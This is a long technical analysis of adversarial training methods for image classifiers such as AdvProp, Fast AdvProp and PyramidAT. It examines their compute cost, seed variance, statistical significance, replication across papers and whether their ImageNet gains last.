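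Using adversarial examples adds computation only during training. A developer who trains one network and uses it for years may barely notice this, but a researcher who has to train dozens of versions needs the extra computation for each one.

### AdvProp on the standard budget

In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues re-implemented AdvProp for ResNet-50 and then looked for a version that needs no more compute than standard training, which lasted 105 epochs. For the runs on the standard budget, they divided 105 by the compute each epoch took relative to a standard epoch, so PGD-5 ran for 15 epochs and PGD-1 for 35.

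| | Budget | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1× | 76.2 | 58.5 | 36.3 | 7.8 |
| AdvProp, PGD-5 | 7× | 77.0 | 52.0 | 42.3 | 12.0 |
| AdvProp, PGD-1 | 3× | 77.5 | 54.3 | 39.5 | 8.6 |
| AdvProp, PGD-5, 15 epochs | 1× | 66.8 | 66.2 | 31.7 | 8.6 |
| AdvProp, PGD-1, 35 epochs | 1× | 73.9 | 59.6 | 36.5 | 9.3 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5 | 56.4 | 38.2 | 8.3 |

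With the full number of epochs, the one-step attack gains 1.3 points of clean accuracy, more than AdvProp gained over any matched baseline in the original paper. It also beats the five-step attack by 0.5 points with less than half the training compute. The five-step attack does better on all three shifted test sets, so the one-step attack is the better choice only for someone who cares mainly about ordinary photographs.

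With the same compute budget as standard training, PGD-5 scores 9.4 points lower than standard training and PGD-1 scores 2.3 points lower. The budget allows PGD-5 only 15 epochs, so the network sees each clean photograph 15 times instead of 105 and gets about a seventh as many parameter updates. Standard training would also do worse on such a short schedule, but Mei and colleagues do not report a 15-epoch run without adversarial examples. The 9.4-point loss therefore includes the effect of shorter training as well as any effect of the adversarial examples, and the shorter training may well account for most of it.

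The short runs show that plain AdvProp does not improve accuracy when the compute budget is small and fixed. Oddly, both runs still beat standard training on Stylized-ImageNet, even though the 15-epoch network is much worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

### How Fast AdvProp reduces the cost

Mei and colleagues kept the separate BN layers, which they believed were essential, and simplified almost everything else. They first reduced the attack from five steps to one, with ε = 1, which lowers the compute per epoch from 7N to 3N.

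Next, they attacked only a fraction p of each batch. The other images remain clean, and the attacked ones no longer appear in their clean form as well. Clean images now cost (1 − p)N, while each attacked image needs K passes for the attack and one for training:

$$\text{cost} = (1-p)N + p(K+1)N = (1+pK)N$$

For p = 0.2 and K = 1, the training compute is 1.2N. Out of every 100 images, 80 need one pass and 20 need two, for a total of 120. Clean accuracy at this stage was 76.6%, compared with 77.5% when every image had an adversarial partner. This version therefore lost 0.9 of the 1.3 points that PGD-1 had gained.

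The third change reuses the parameter gradient from the attack. One backward pass can produce gradients for both the pixels and the parameters. Mei and colleagues add the parameter gradient from the attack's single pass to the training update, so the network also learns from the image with its random starting noise, without an additional pass. To do this, they had to replace attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label with attacks that raise the loss for the correct label, because parameter gradients computed with a wrong label would teach the network the wrong answer.

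Reusing gradients caused two failures. Attacks normally run the network in test mode, where batch normalization uses its running averages. Combining this with gradient reuse made training unstable, and the loss stopped being a valid number. The researchers then switched the attack to batch statistics, which led to the second failure: the network classified 88.0% of the adversarial training images correctly but only 73.3% of the clean ones.

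This looks like the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had found. Mei and colleagues trace it to BN. The same images shared a batch during the attack and again during training, so the batch statistics could carry information about the labels from one pass to the next. Their remedy is shuffling BN, which redistributes the adversarial images among the processors before training on them. Each processor calculates its own batch statistics, so each image is then normalised alongside different ones. In their test, this change raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%.

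Mei and colleagues make two more adjustments to rebalance the training update. Each attacked image now contributes twice, once with random noise and once with the finished perturbation, so they halve the weight of both losses. They also rescale the gradients so that the shared layers, the main BN and the auxiliary BN learn at a similar speed. Without rescaling, the BN layers change more slowly because the shared layers learn from every image, while the main BN learns from only 80% of them and the auxiliary BN from 20%. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent with and without each adjustment.

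| | Learning speeds unequal | Learning speeds equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight for attacked images | 76.20 | 76.35 |
| Half weight for attacked images | 76.27 | 76.53 |

Without these adjustments, Fast AdvProp is no better than standard training. The differences in the table range from 35 to 165 validation images, and the paper does not report how much results vary across repeated runs, so the ranking of the two middle results is weak evidence of which is better.

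Mei and colleagues divide the 105 epochs by 1.2 and train for 87. They also try other fractions, always with the standard budget. The last row below gives the number of epochs multiplied by the share of images left clean.

| Fraction attacked | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 76.2 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| Epochs | 105 | 94 | 87 | 79 | 70 |
| Average clean views of each photograph | 105 | 84 | 70 | 53 | 35 |

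The paper attributes the fall in accuracy at higher fractions to the smaller number of epochs. But the number of times the network sees each clean photograph falls much faster, by two thirds at a fraction of 0.5, and could matter at least as much. At 0.2, the network matches or slightly exceeds the accuracy of standard training after seeing each clean photograph a third less often, so the noisy and adversarial versions must make up for the missing clean ones.

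### Other networks and tasks at equal cost

Fast AdvProp raises ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.3 points, or about 150 validation images. A gain this small on one model could easily be chance, so the larger ResNets are a useful check. Each cell lists standard training first, then Fast AdvProp.

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (%) | 76.2 → 76.5 | 77.8 → 77.8 | 78.3 → 78.6 |
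| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 58.5 → 56.4 | 54.7 → 51.7 | 52.3 → 49.8 |
| ImageNet-R (%) | 36.3 → 38.2 | 40.1 → 41.0 | 40.5 → 42.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (%) | 7.8 → 8.3 | 9.1 → 10.8 | 10.5 → 12.4 |

Gains grow steadily with network size only on Stylized-ImageNet, although Mei and colleagues write that their method scales better with larger networks. On ImageNet, the average gain is 0.2 points and the middle-sized network gains nothing. But all nine results on the shifted test sets improve, so the method still helps there when compute is equal.

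The 15-epoch version of AdvProp does badly on the larger networks too, with clean accuracy of 68.6% on ResNet-101 and 69.0% on ResNet-152. But it beats Fast AdvProp on Stylized-ImageNet at every network size. Mei and colleagues suspect that AdvProp's larger share of adversarial images leads the network to rely more on shape.

They also combined Fast AdvProp with two common augmentations. Mixup blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Both need longer training, so the Mixup runs had a budget of 180 epochs and the CutMix runs 210, with or without adversarial examples. Robustness to distribution shift improved, and the paper describes clean accuracy as comparable but gives no figures for it.

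| | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 58.9 | 35.2 | 5.5 |
| CutMix and Fast AdvProp | 55.0 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| Mixup | 53.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Mixup and Fast AdvProp | 52.2 | 41.7 | 10.9 |

(The paper's text gives the improvements with CutMix as 2.1 on ImageNet-C and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but the table's figures differ by 3.9 and 1.5.)

If these are also ResNet-50 results, as the baselines suggest, Mixup alone beats PGD-1 AdvProp on all three sets. Mixup uses about 1.7 times the standard training compute, while PGD-1 AdvProp uses three times.

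The last test was object detection, in which a network locates objects as well as naming them. Mei and colleagues trained RetinaNet, a detection network, on the COCO dataset for 24 epochs with standard training and for 20 epochs with Fast AdvProp. They measured mean average precision, which rewards correct boxes and labels and penalises false ones. Both versions scored 35.8% on clean images, but on corrupted images Fast AdvProp scored 19.0%, compared with 17.6% for standard training.

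### Standard training with the same extra computation

Instead of shrinking AdvProp to the standard budget, one can give standard training three or seven times as much computation and see whether it matches AdvProp's accuracy. For the ResNet-50 above, that would mean training for 315 or 735 epochs. Most of the papers do not include this comparison.

| | Cost of adversarial training | Standard training with extra computation |
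|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 3N to 9N | None reported |
| Mei and colleagues | 3N and 7N, then cut to the standard budget | None reported |
| Herrmann and colleagues | 7N | Longer training of ViT-B/16, described in one sentence |
| Chiang and colleagues | 3N to 7N | None reported |

Herrmann and colleagues answer the objection directly, stating that more training time does not improve their ViT-B/16 baseline. But the main paper doesn't give the length or accuracy of the longer run, so a reader cannot tell whether they trained for twice or seven times as long.

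Some of the other experiments are partial controls. In the AdvProp paper, mixed training with one set of BN layers used the same attack and number of passes as AdvProp but lowered the accuracy of every ResNet, so extra passes do not automatically raise accuracy. Herrmann and colleagues also trained ViT-B/16 with random noise, which had almost no effect. If those runs also included the clean images, as PixelAT does, they took about 2N, and the extra training on altered copies made little difference without an attack.

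Research on optimisers suggests that ResNets might have lost accuracy in the missing runs if trained for long enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) reports that standard training on ImageNet generally overfits significantly between 200 and 400 epochs. Its ResNet-101 scored 78.8% after 100 epochs and 77.7% after 400. In *SALR* (2020), a paper on learning rates, ResNet-152 fell from 78.83% after 200 epochs to 78.20% after 500, and DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, fell from 77.61% to 77.13%.

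Training a ResNet for longer would therefore probably not have been enough to match AdvProp. This is less certain for the EfficientNets, because they were trained with AutoAugment and strong augmentation delays overfitting. Mixup and CutMix likewise need the longer schedules that Mei and colleagues used for them. A stricter control would combine extra epochs with augmentation strong enough to make them useful. None of the four papers compares AdvProp or PyramidAT with such a baseline at equal compute.

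A developer could also spend the computation on a different training method. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), introduced in 2020, resembles an adversarial attack on the network's parameters. At each update, it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This takes two passes per image, or 2N per epoch. The gains below are in points over each paper's own standard training. SAM and its baseline were both trained for 100 epochs.

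| | Cost | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 2N | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| AdvProp with PGD-5, Xie and colleagues | 7N | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

SAM improves accuracy at least as much as AdvProp with less than a third of the training compute, and it started from baselines that were 0.4 to 0.6 points higher. In *SALR*, SAM also outperformed standard training at equal compute, with ResNet-152 scoring 80.00% after 100 epochs with SAM and 78.83% after 200 epochs of standard training. SAM's advantage over AdvProp is smaller when AdvProp uses an attack that needs less compute, since the PGD-1 version raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.3 points at 3N.

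### A larger network for the same training cost

Extra computation can also be used to train a larger network. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 need roughly two and three times as much computation per image as ResNet-50, so Mei and colleagues' standard-training results allow a rough comparison at equal compute. The budget is measured relative to standard training of ResNet-50.

| | Training budget | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
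|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, standard | about 2× | 77.8 | 54.7 | 40.1 | 9.1 |
| ResNet-152, standard | about 3× | 78.3 | 52.3 | 40.5 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp with PGD-1 | 3× | 77.5 | 54.3 | 39.5 | 8.6 |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp with PGD-5 | 7× | 77.0 | 52.0 | 42.3 | 12.0 |

At three times the training compute, the larger network does better on all four test sets. Training with the five-step attack gives better results than ResNet-152 on the shifted sets, though only by 0.3 units on ImageNet-C, and it takes more than twice as much compute.

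AdvProp compares better with enlarging the network among the largest EfficientNets, where added size had begun to yield little. B8 needs about 1.7 times as much computation per image as B7 and is 0.3 points more accurate. If each further 1.7-fold increase in computation added another 0.3 points, seven times the compute would allow almost four increases and gain about 1.1 points, compared with 0.7 from five-step AdvProp. The 1.1-point estimate is probably too high, since returns tend to shrink as networks grow, and Xie and colleagues trained nothing larger than B8.

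A larger network also needs more computation for every image it classifies. B6 with AdvProp and B8 with standard training both score 84.8%. Training B6 with five-step AdvProp takes about twice as much computation as training B8 for the same number of epochs, but B8 then needs more than three times as much as B6 to classify each image. AdvProp therefore uses less total computation to reach that accuracy if the network will classify enough images to offset the extra training.

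## Checking whether the gains repeat

AdvProp's gains in clean accuracy range from a few tenths of a point to 0.9 points, and each compares one training run with another. Differences of that size can arise by chance from the images in the test set or from random choices during training. Selecting settings on the same images used to measure the reported accuracy can add a little more. All three effects are small on ImageNet, and each can be estimated.

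### Sampling error and paired comparisons

If a network classifies a share p of all possible photographs correctly, its score on n randomly drawn ones has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true accuracy of 85% and a random sample of 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.16 points, so about 95% of such samples would give a score within 0.31 points of the true value. The standard error of the difference between two scores from separate samples is 0.23 points. EfficientNet-B7's gain from AdvProp, 0.7 points or 350 images, is three times that standard error, while a gain of 0.3 points is only 1.3 times.

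This calculation is too pessimistic, because both networks classify the same 50,000 images. Most photographs are easy for both or hard for both, and these contribute nothing to the difference. Only the images that exactly one of the two networks gets right matter. Let b be the number that only the new network classifies correctly, and c the number that only the baseline does. The gain is then (b − c)/n, and its standard error is roughly

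$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The counts below are invented, but they add up to B7's published scores of 84.5% and 85.2%.

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AdvProp right | 39,925 | 2,675 |
| AdvProp wrong | 2,325 | 5,075 |

Here b + c is 5,000, so the standard error is 71 images, or 0.14 points. The gain is now five standard errors instead of three. The same gain would be more certain if the two networks differed on fewer images.

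Papers usually report only the overall scores, which leaves b and c unknown. Anyone could count them for the EfficientNets, since Google released both versions. But the released baselines were trained on about 2% fewer images, so the comparison would slightly favour AdvProp.

### Variation between training runs

The initial parameters, the order of the images and the augmentation of each image are all random. A training program derives these choices from one number, the seed, so two runs with different seeds produce networks with different scores.

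*ResNet strikes back* (2021), a paper on better training recipes, reports the accuracy of ResNet-50 after 300 epochs for each of 100 seeds.

| | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.72 | 0.10 | 79.50 | 79.98 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 85.37 | 0.08 | 85.21 | 85.55 |
| ImageNetV2 | 67.99 | 0.23 | 67.39 | 68.69 |

Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found much the same with 50 seeds. The standard deviation on ImageNet was about 0.1 points, and the best run beat the worst by about 0.5. The runs differed only in the last layer's starting weights and in how the images fell into batches, since all the other layers started from the same pre-trained weights. Picard notes that many researchers consider a 0.5-point difference on ImageNet significant enough to publish.

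With a standard deviation of 0.10 points for one run, the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 0.14. A gap of more than 0.3 points would occur by chance in about one of thirty comparisons. The gains of 0.7 points for B7 and 1.79 for PyramidAT are well above 0.3, but a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 on one small EfficientNet is not.

A seed that scores well on one test set does not seem to produce a better network overall. In *ResNet strikes back*, the seed with the highest accuracy on ImageNet was not the best on ImageNetV2, and the two scores were only weakly related. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) concludes that performance varies substantially between repeated runs on a given test set, but very little on the distribution the test set comes from. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness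 Across Model Seeds* (2026), Jordan found a correlation of only 3.1% between the same runs' scores on two test sets.

Jordan explains this by proposing that runs make approximately independent errors, as if the result on each borderline image were a separate coin toss in every run. If so, the paired standard error already includes the variation between seeds, which should not be added again. The two figures above fit this account, since the hypothetical 5,000 disagreements and the 100 real seeds both imply an error of 0.14 points.

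None of these runs trained on adversarial examples, and doing so might make results less stable. Some properties of a network vary far more between seeds than its accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* studies the share of inputs for which a proof rules out any successful small perturbation. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 points.

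The accuracy tables for AdvProp, Fast AdvProp, PyramidAT and its universal variant give a single figure for each result, with no spread across seeds. In related experiments, Merchant and colleagues averaged their CIFAR-10 results over ten runs.

Agreement between different networks partly makes up for the missing repeats. At ε = 1, all eight EfficientNets from B0 to B7 gained from AdvProp, by 0.33 points on average. If each gain has a standard deviation of 0.14, the standard deviation of their average is only 0.05, so luck in a few runs cannot explain it. Fast AdvProp also has something close to a repeat in an appendix, where Mei and colleagues remove the random starting point from the attack and ResNet-50 scores 76.46% instead of 76.53%. Both scores are above the baseline of 76.2%, but that baseline is a single run, and if it scored low by chance, both gains are too large.

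### Choosing settings on the validation images

The labels of ImageNet's official test set are not public, so researchers generally use the validation set both to choose settings and to report accuracy. If several settings are equally good and their scores differ only by seed, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the best of four will score about 0.10 points above the average, the best of ten about 0.15 and the best of a hundred about 0.25. This closely matches *ResNet strikes back*, where the best of 100 seeds scored 0.26 points above the mean.

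Choosing the best of four values of ε for each EfficientNet could therefore add about 0.1 points to AdvProp's gain. That hardly matters for B7, but for B0 it would be about a third of the reported 0.3-point gain.

The training recipes in *ResNet strikes back* also came from a search on the validation set. To limit the problem, the researchers tried only coarsely spaced settings and scored only the final version of each network, not the best one from the last few epochs. Even so, their reference run scored 0.13 points above the average of the 100 seeds.

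The usual way to check a gain is to measure it again on a second test set, such as ImageNetV2. But ImageNetV2 has only 10,000 images, and the difference between two runs on it has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. PyramidAT's gain of 3.33 points on ImageNetV2 is large enough to confirm, but a gain the size of AdvProp's could easily go undetected.

### ResNet-50 in three papers

Three papers report results for ResNet-50 with two sets of BN layers and a five-step pixel attack.

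| | Standard training (%) | With adversarial examples (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AdvProp | 76.7 | 77.1 | +0.4 |
| Re-implementation for Fast AdvProp | 76.2 | 77.0 | +0.8 |
| PixelAT, in the PyramidAT paper | 76.70 | 77.37 | +0.67 |

The largest gain is twice the smallest, but chance differences of 0.2 points are normal when comparing two gains, because the comparison involves four training runs. The three results are compatible with a true gain of about 0.6 points. Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from the baselines, since the networks trained with AdvProp score almost the same. Against a baseline of 76.7%, the re-implementation would have gained 0.3 points. The lower baseline is not unusual, as *ResNet strikes back* lists 76.1% for PyTorch's standard recipe.

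The attacks also differ slightly, because PixelAT targets a randomly chosen label. Herrmann and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 with the pyramid attack and reached 77.48%, only 0.11 points above PixelAT. On ViT-B/16, the pyramid attack had added 1.29 points. Its advantage over pixel perturbations therefore did not clearly carry over to this convolutional network.

The improvement on ImageNet-R repeats well, at 6.0 points for AdvProp in the re-implementation and 5.5 for PixelAT. The gains on Stylized-ImageNet were less consistent, at 4.2 and 1.7 points. Results on ImageNet-C are hard to compare because Mei and colleagues report a baseline mCE of 58.5, while the other two papers report 74.8 and 74.90. Mei and colleagues may have averaged the error rates without dividing by AlexNet's.

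Fast AdvProp and PyramidAT both support AdvProp's original result, but the three groups are not fully independent. Cihang Xie, the first author of AdvProp, is the last author of Fast AdvProp, and Alan Yuille of Johns Hopkins University worked on both. The PyramidAT paper shares no authors with AdvProp, but all its authors were at Google Research, and four of AdvProp's six authors were at Google, where Xie did the work during an internship.

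### One perturbation for the whole dataset

PyramidAT has had a more independent test. Chiang and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Meta, none of whom co-wrote the PyramidAT paper, used it to train ViT-S/16, a transformer with 22 million parameters. They compared it with their own method, universal pyramid adversarial training, which needs less compute.

The universal version keeps one perturbation for the entire dataset, instead of one for each image, and adjusts it throughout training. It has the same three levels as PyramidAT, with a total of 151,263 adjustable values for a 224-pixel colour image.

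1. The training program sets every value of the perturbation to zero.
2. It draws a batch of images and adds the current perturbation to a copy of each.
3. It computes the loss on the clean images and on the perturbed copies, and adds the two, with a weight λ on the second.
4. A single backward pass gives the gradients for both the network's parameters and the perturbation.
5. The program adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and moves each value of the perturbation by a fixed step in the direction that raises it.
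6. It returns to step 2 with a new batch and the updated perturbation.

The attack needs no passes of its own, so an epoch costs 2N instead of the 7N of five-step PyramidAT. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$$

In ordinary mixed training, the attack maximizes the loss on each image before the losses are averaged, so it can exploit the weaknesses of each image. Suppose one pattern gives two images losses of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. Separate perturbations achieve an average loss of 3, but a shared, or universal, one achieves only 2. Chiang and colleagues found that the universal attack raised the network's error much less than the individual one throughout training, even though the universal attack had a larger ε (8 instead of 6).

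A shared perturbation should also avoid label leaking, an advantage the paper does not mention. Because the perturbation is the same for every image, it cannot carry information about any particular image's label.

### PyramidAT on a smaller transformer

Chiang and colleagues trained every network for 300 epochs, with either weak augmentation (random crops and flips) or strong augmentation (the same plus RandAugment and Mixup). In one version of their method, ε shrinks by 90% during training. The idea is that large perturbations speed up learning at first but later take the images too far from ordinary photographs. The gains are as printed in the paper, and a few differ by 0.01 to 0.03 from those implied by the accuracies beside them.

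| | Weak augmentation (%) | Gain | Strong augmentation (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.90 | | 79.85 | |
| PyramidAT, 1 step | 73.52 | +0.62 | 79.46 | −0.38 |
| PyramidAT, 2 steps | 73.95 | +1.05 | 79.87 | +0.03 |
| PyramidAT, 3 steps | 74.68 | +1.78 | 80.19 | +0.35 |
| PyramidAT, 4 steps | 74.80 | +1.90 | 80.04 | +0.22 |
| PyramidAT, 5 steps | 74.18 | +1.28 | 80.10 | +0.26 |
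| Universal, fixed ε | 74.57 | +1.67 | 80.28 | +0.44 |
| Universal, shrinking ε | 74.87 | +1.97 | 80.15 | +0.31 |

With weak augmentation, both methods clearly help. With strong augmentation, the usual five-step PyramidAT gains 0.26 points, or about 130 images, which is less than two standard deviations for a pair of runs. The one-step version loses accuracy. The universal version gains 0.44 points in less than a third of the five-step version's training time.

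The 0.44-point gain is the best result from six values of ε. The paper also reports universal training with only single-pixel perturbations for five of those values. All these networks used strong augmentation, and the table gives their clean accuracy as a percentage.

| ε | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, three levels | 79.89 | 80.23 | 80.15 | 80.28 | 80.13 | 80.04 |
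| Universal, single pixels | 79.73 | 79.81 | 79.64 | – | 79.65 | 79.75 |

The runs in each row are similar enough to serve as rough repeats. Every three-level network beats every single-pixel network, so the coarse squares almost certainly help universal training. The gain over standard training is less certain because it depends on one baseline run. The gain averages 0.27 points over the six values of ε, a fairer estimate than 0.44. Removing the clean images from the training loss lowered accuracy to 1.76 points below standard training.

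Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate validation set, and they repeated the comparison of ε values on ImageNetV2 as a check. ε = 8 did best there too, with a gain of 0.43 points, but that is only 43 images, little more than the typical difference between two seeds. Surprisingly, the baseline reaches 79.81% on ImageNetV2, almost the same as on ImageNet, whereas the ViT-B/16 of Herrmann and colleagues scored 12 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. ImageNetV2 exists in several versions, and Chiang and colleagues may have used an easier one.

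PyramidAT's gains on the shifted test sets repeated much better. The figures below are for strong augmentation, and the last column gives the change Herrmann and colleagues reported for ViT-B/16.

| | Standard training (%) | PyramidAT, 5 steps (%) | Universal, ε = 8 (%) | Change with PyramidAT | Original change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 27.52 | 30.04 | 29.08 | +2.52 | +5.51 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.65 | 38.63 | 35.45 | +4.98 | +9.42 |
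| ImageNet-Sketch | 15.08 | 17.80 | 16.89 | +2.72 | +7.69 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 17.06 | 21.21 | 17.74 | +4.15 | +8.12 |

These gains are between a third and just over half the size of the original ones, while the gain in clean accuracy is only about a seventh the size of the original. The universal version has higher clean accuracy than five-step PyramidAT but does worse on all four sets. Raising its ε to 12 narrows the gap on three of them but not on ImageNet-A.

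The two papers' baseline networks have almost the same clean accuracy but surprisingly different scores on other test sets. Chiang and colleagues' baseline scores 10 points higher than the original ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A and 14 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch. The two groups may have prepared the test images differently, so the changes from each baseline are easier to compare than the scores.

### Why the gain fell from 1.79 points to 0.26

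Seed variation cannot explain the 1.5-point difference between the two gains. Network size is a more obvious explanation, because ViT-B/16 has about four times as many parameters as ViT-S/16. But Herrmann and colleagues also reported a gain of 1.34 points for ViT-Ti/16, a smaller network than either of those.

The training recipe seems more important. Chiang and colleagues note that their ViT-S/16 baseline performs about as well as the much larger ViT-B/16 baseline in the PyramidAT paper. Their recipe evidently gets more accuracy from each parameter and may leave less for adversarial examples to improve. Their results support this, since stronger augmentation cut the gain from five-step PyramidAT by about 1 point and the gain from the universal version by 1.2. The recipe may also explain the ViT-Ti/16 result. Its baseline was 64.27%, while *ResNet strikes back* lists 72.2% and 74.7% for a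 transformer of that size under two other recipes.

Dropout could matter too, since the original gain depended on matching it between the clean and adversarial branches. Chiang and colleagues do not mention Dropout, and the settings they list do not include stochastic depth either. A mismatch could explain much of the shortfall if Dropout was on for clean images only, but there was no mismatch if their networks used neither technique.

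The two papers may also differ in the attack's target. Herrmann and colleagues aimed at a random label to prevent label leaking. Chiang and colleagues give an objective that raises the loss for the correct label, and they do not mention random labels. Leaking would be worst with the single-step attack, which lost accuracy, and would not affect the universal perturbation, which did best. This explanation fits the results well, but neither paper tests it.

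Chiang and colleagues also examined the trained networks and could not find a single mechanism behind both methods. Networks tend to do better on new images when small changes to their parameters barely affect the loss, and SAM searches for such parameters. PyramidAT made the loss more sensitive to these changes than standard training did, while the universal version made no noticeable difference. Chiang and colleagues' attention maps show sparse attention for PyramidAT, whereas Herrmann and colleagues found that it spreads more evenly over the image. This disagreement casts doubt on explanations of the gain that rely on these maps.

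### Scoring the released networks again

Outside developers have tested Google's AdvProp networks many times, but nearly always by running the released weights on the test images. These tests can reveal a mistake in the published score, but not whether someone else would get the same gain by repeating the training.

The largest collection of such scores is in timm, a library of image networks for PyTorch. Hugging Face's *timm documentation* links to results for every pre-trained network in the library, on ImageNet and on shifted test sets. The tables cover ImageNet-ReaL and ImageNetV2, and the maintainers rechecked them with several software versions in October 2025, according to Hugging Face's list of changes. But the paper's authors trained the AdvProp weights in TensorFlow, and Ross Wightman only converted them for PyTorch, according to the *Model card for tf_efficientnet_b0.ap_in1k*.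 MMPretrain's scores come from the same weights, so agreement with the paper confirms only one set of training runs.

Converted models can still be tested incorrectly. According to the package notes on PyPI, the AdvProp version of B8 requires different pixel scaling from the RandAugment version. Using the same scaling for both could make one look less accurate than it is.

Scoring the same weights on new photographs is more informative. If, as Jordan found, seeds that score well on one test set by luck do no better than others on a second, then the gain measured on ImageNetV2 is free of both seed luck and the choice of ε. The estimate would be imprecise, because a gain of 0.7 points is only about twice the standard deviation between two runs on ImageNetV2. ImageNet-ReaL can't be used for this check because it reuses the validation images.

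### Training the networks again

The timm documentation separately lists the networks that Wightman trained himself, including an EfficientNet-B3 that scores 82.08% at 300 pixels, 0.2 points above the best AdvProp result for that network. This shows that an outside developer can train a strong EfficientNet, but it does not test AdvProp because there is no matching run with adversarial examples.

Most retraining experiments have used other networks, such as ResNet-50 in the two later papers compared above and ViT-B/16 in the experiment by Mao and colleagues. None of these experiments used EfficientNet-B7 or B8, so the evidence for AdvProp's best-known results, 85.2% and 85.5%, still comes from Xie and colleagues' own runs.

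Computing time is probably one reason for this. For ViT-S/16, five seeds each of standard training and five-step PyramidAT would take 508 hours, or about three weeks, on the eight processors that Chiang and colleagues used. If accuracy varies between seeds as much as it does for ResNet-50, the gain measured from those ten runs would have a standard error of about 0.06 points, small enough to tell whether the 0.26-point gain is real.

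## Whether the gains last as models and training recipes improve

A gain in accuracy can last in three ways: the record it set can stand, the method can still improve stronger networks, or developers can keep using the method. AdvProp held its record for only about three months, but later networks may have scored higher because they were larger or had more training data, so losing the record does not mean that the method stopped working. Some of those networks started from weights trained with AdvProp.

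### The ImageNet record after AdvProp

In November 2019, EfficientNet-B8 trained with AdvProp reached 85.5%, then the best ImageNet accuracy without extra training data. *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) reported 85.8% in February 2020. A month later, *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2020) reported 85.7% and also claimed the record, without citing MaxUp. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021) then exceeded both results with NFNets, a new family of convolutional networks.

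| Date | Network | Accuracy (%) | Adversarial examples in the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp | 85.5 | Yes |
| February 2020 | EfficientNet-B8 with MaxUp | 85.8 | A related method |
| March 2020 | FixEfficientNet-B8 | 85.7 | Yes, through AdvProp's weights |
| February 2021 | NFNet-F5 | 86.0 | None listed |
| February 2021 | NFNet-F6 with SAM | 86.5 | None listed |

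By 2022, the transformer VOLO-D5 had reached 87.1% without extra data, and Bai and colleagues raised this to 87.3% by adding adversarial examples to its training. Such examples were therefore still used to train some of the most accurate networks more than two years after AdvProp.

### MaxUp trains on the hardest of four random images

MaxUp makes m randomly altered versions of each training image and trains only on the one with the highest loss:

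$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,m\}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)\Big]$$

Here x_i is the i-th altered version and y_i is its label. Gong and colleagues made four versions of each image with CutMix, pasting in different patches, and fine-tuned B8 for five epochs. They call MaxUp a "lightweight" variant of adversarial training. Like an attack, it looks for images that are hard for the network, but it picks from random candidates instead of using the gradient to compute a perturbation.

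The paper analyses a simpler case, in which the alterations are small random noise with standard deviation σ. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, adding noise z changes the loss by roughly g·z. Over many draws these changes average to zero, so ordinary training on noisy images adds no penalty at this level of approximation. The largest of several changes does not average to zero:

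$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i L(\theta, x+z_i, y)\Big] \approx L(\theta, x, y) + c\,\lVert g\rVert_2$$

The constant c grows in proportion to σ√(log m) and is about 1.03σ for four draws. MaxUp therefore pushes the network towards a loss that changes little when the pixels change.

A gradient attack raises the loss much more. One signed step of size ε raises it by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. If all 150,528 values in a 224-pixel colour image had equally large gradients, and σ equalled ε, the attack would raise the loss about 380 times as much as the worst of four random draws. This helps explain why adversarial perturbations affected the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and random noise hardly did. However, CutMix makes large changes to an image, so the approximation does not apply directly to the record-setting network.

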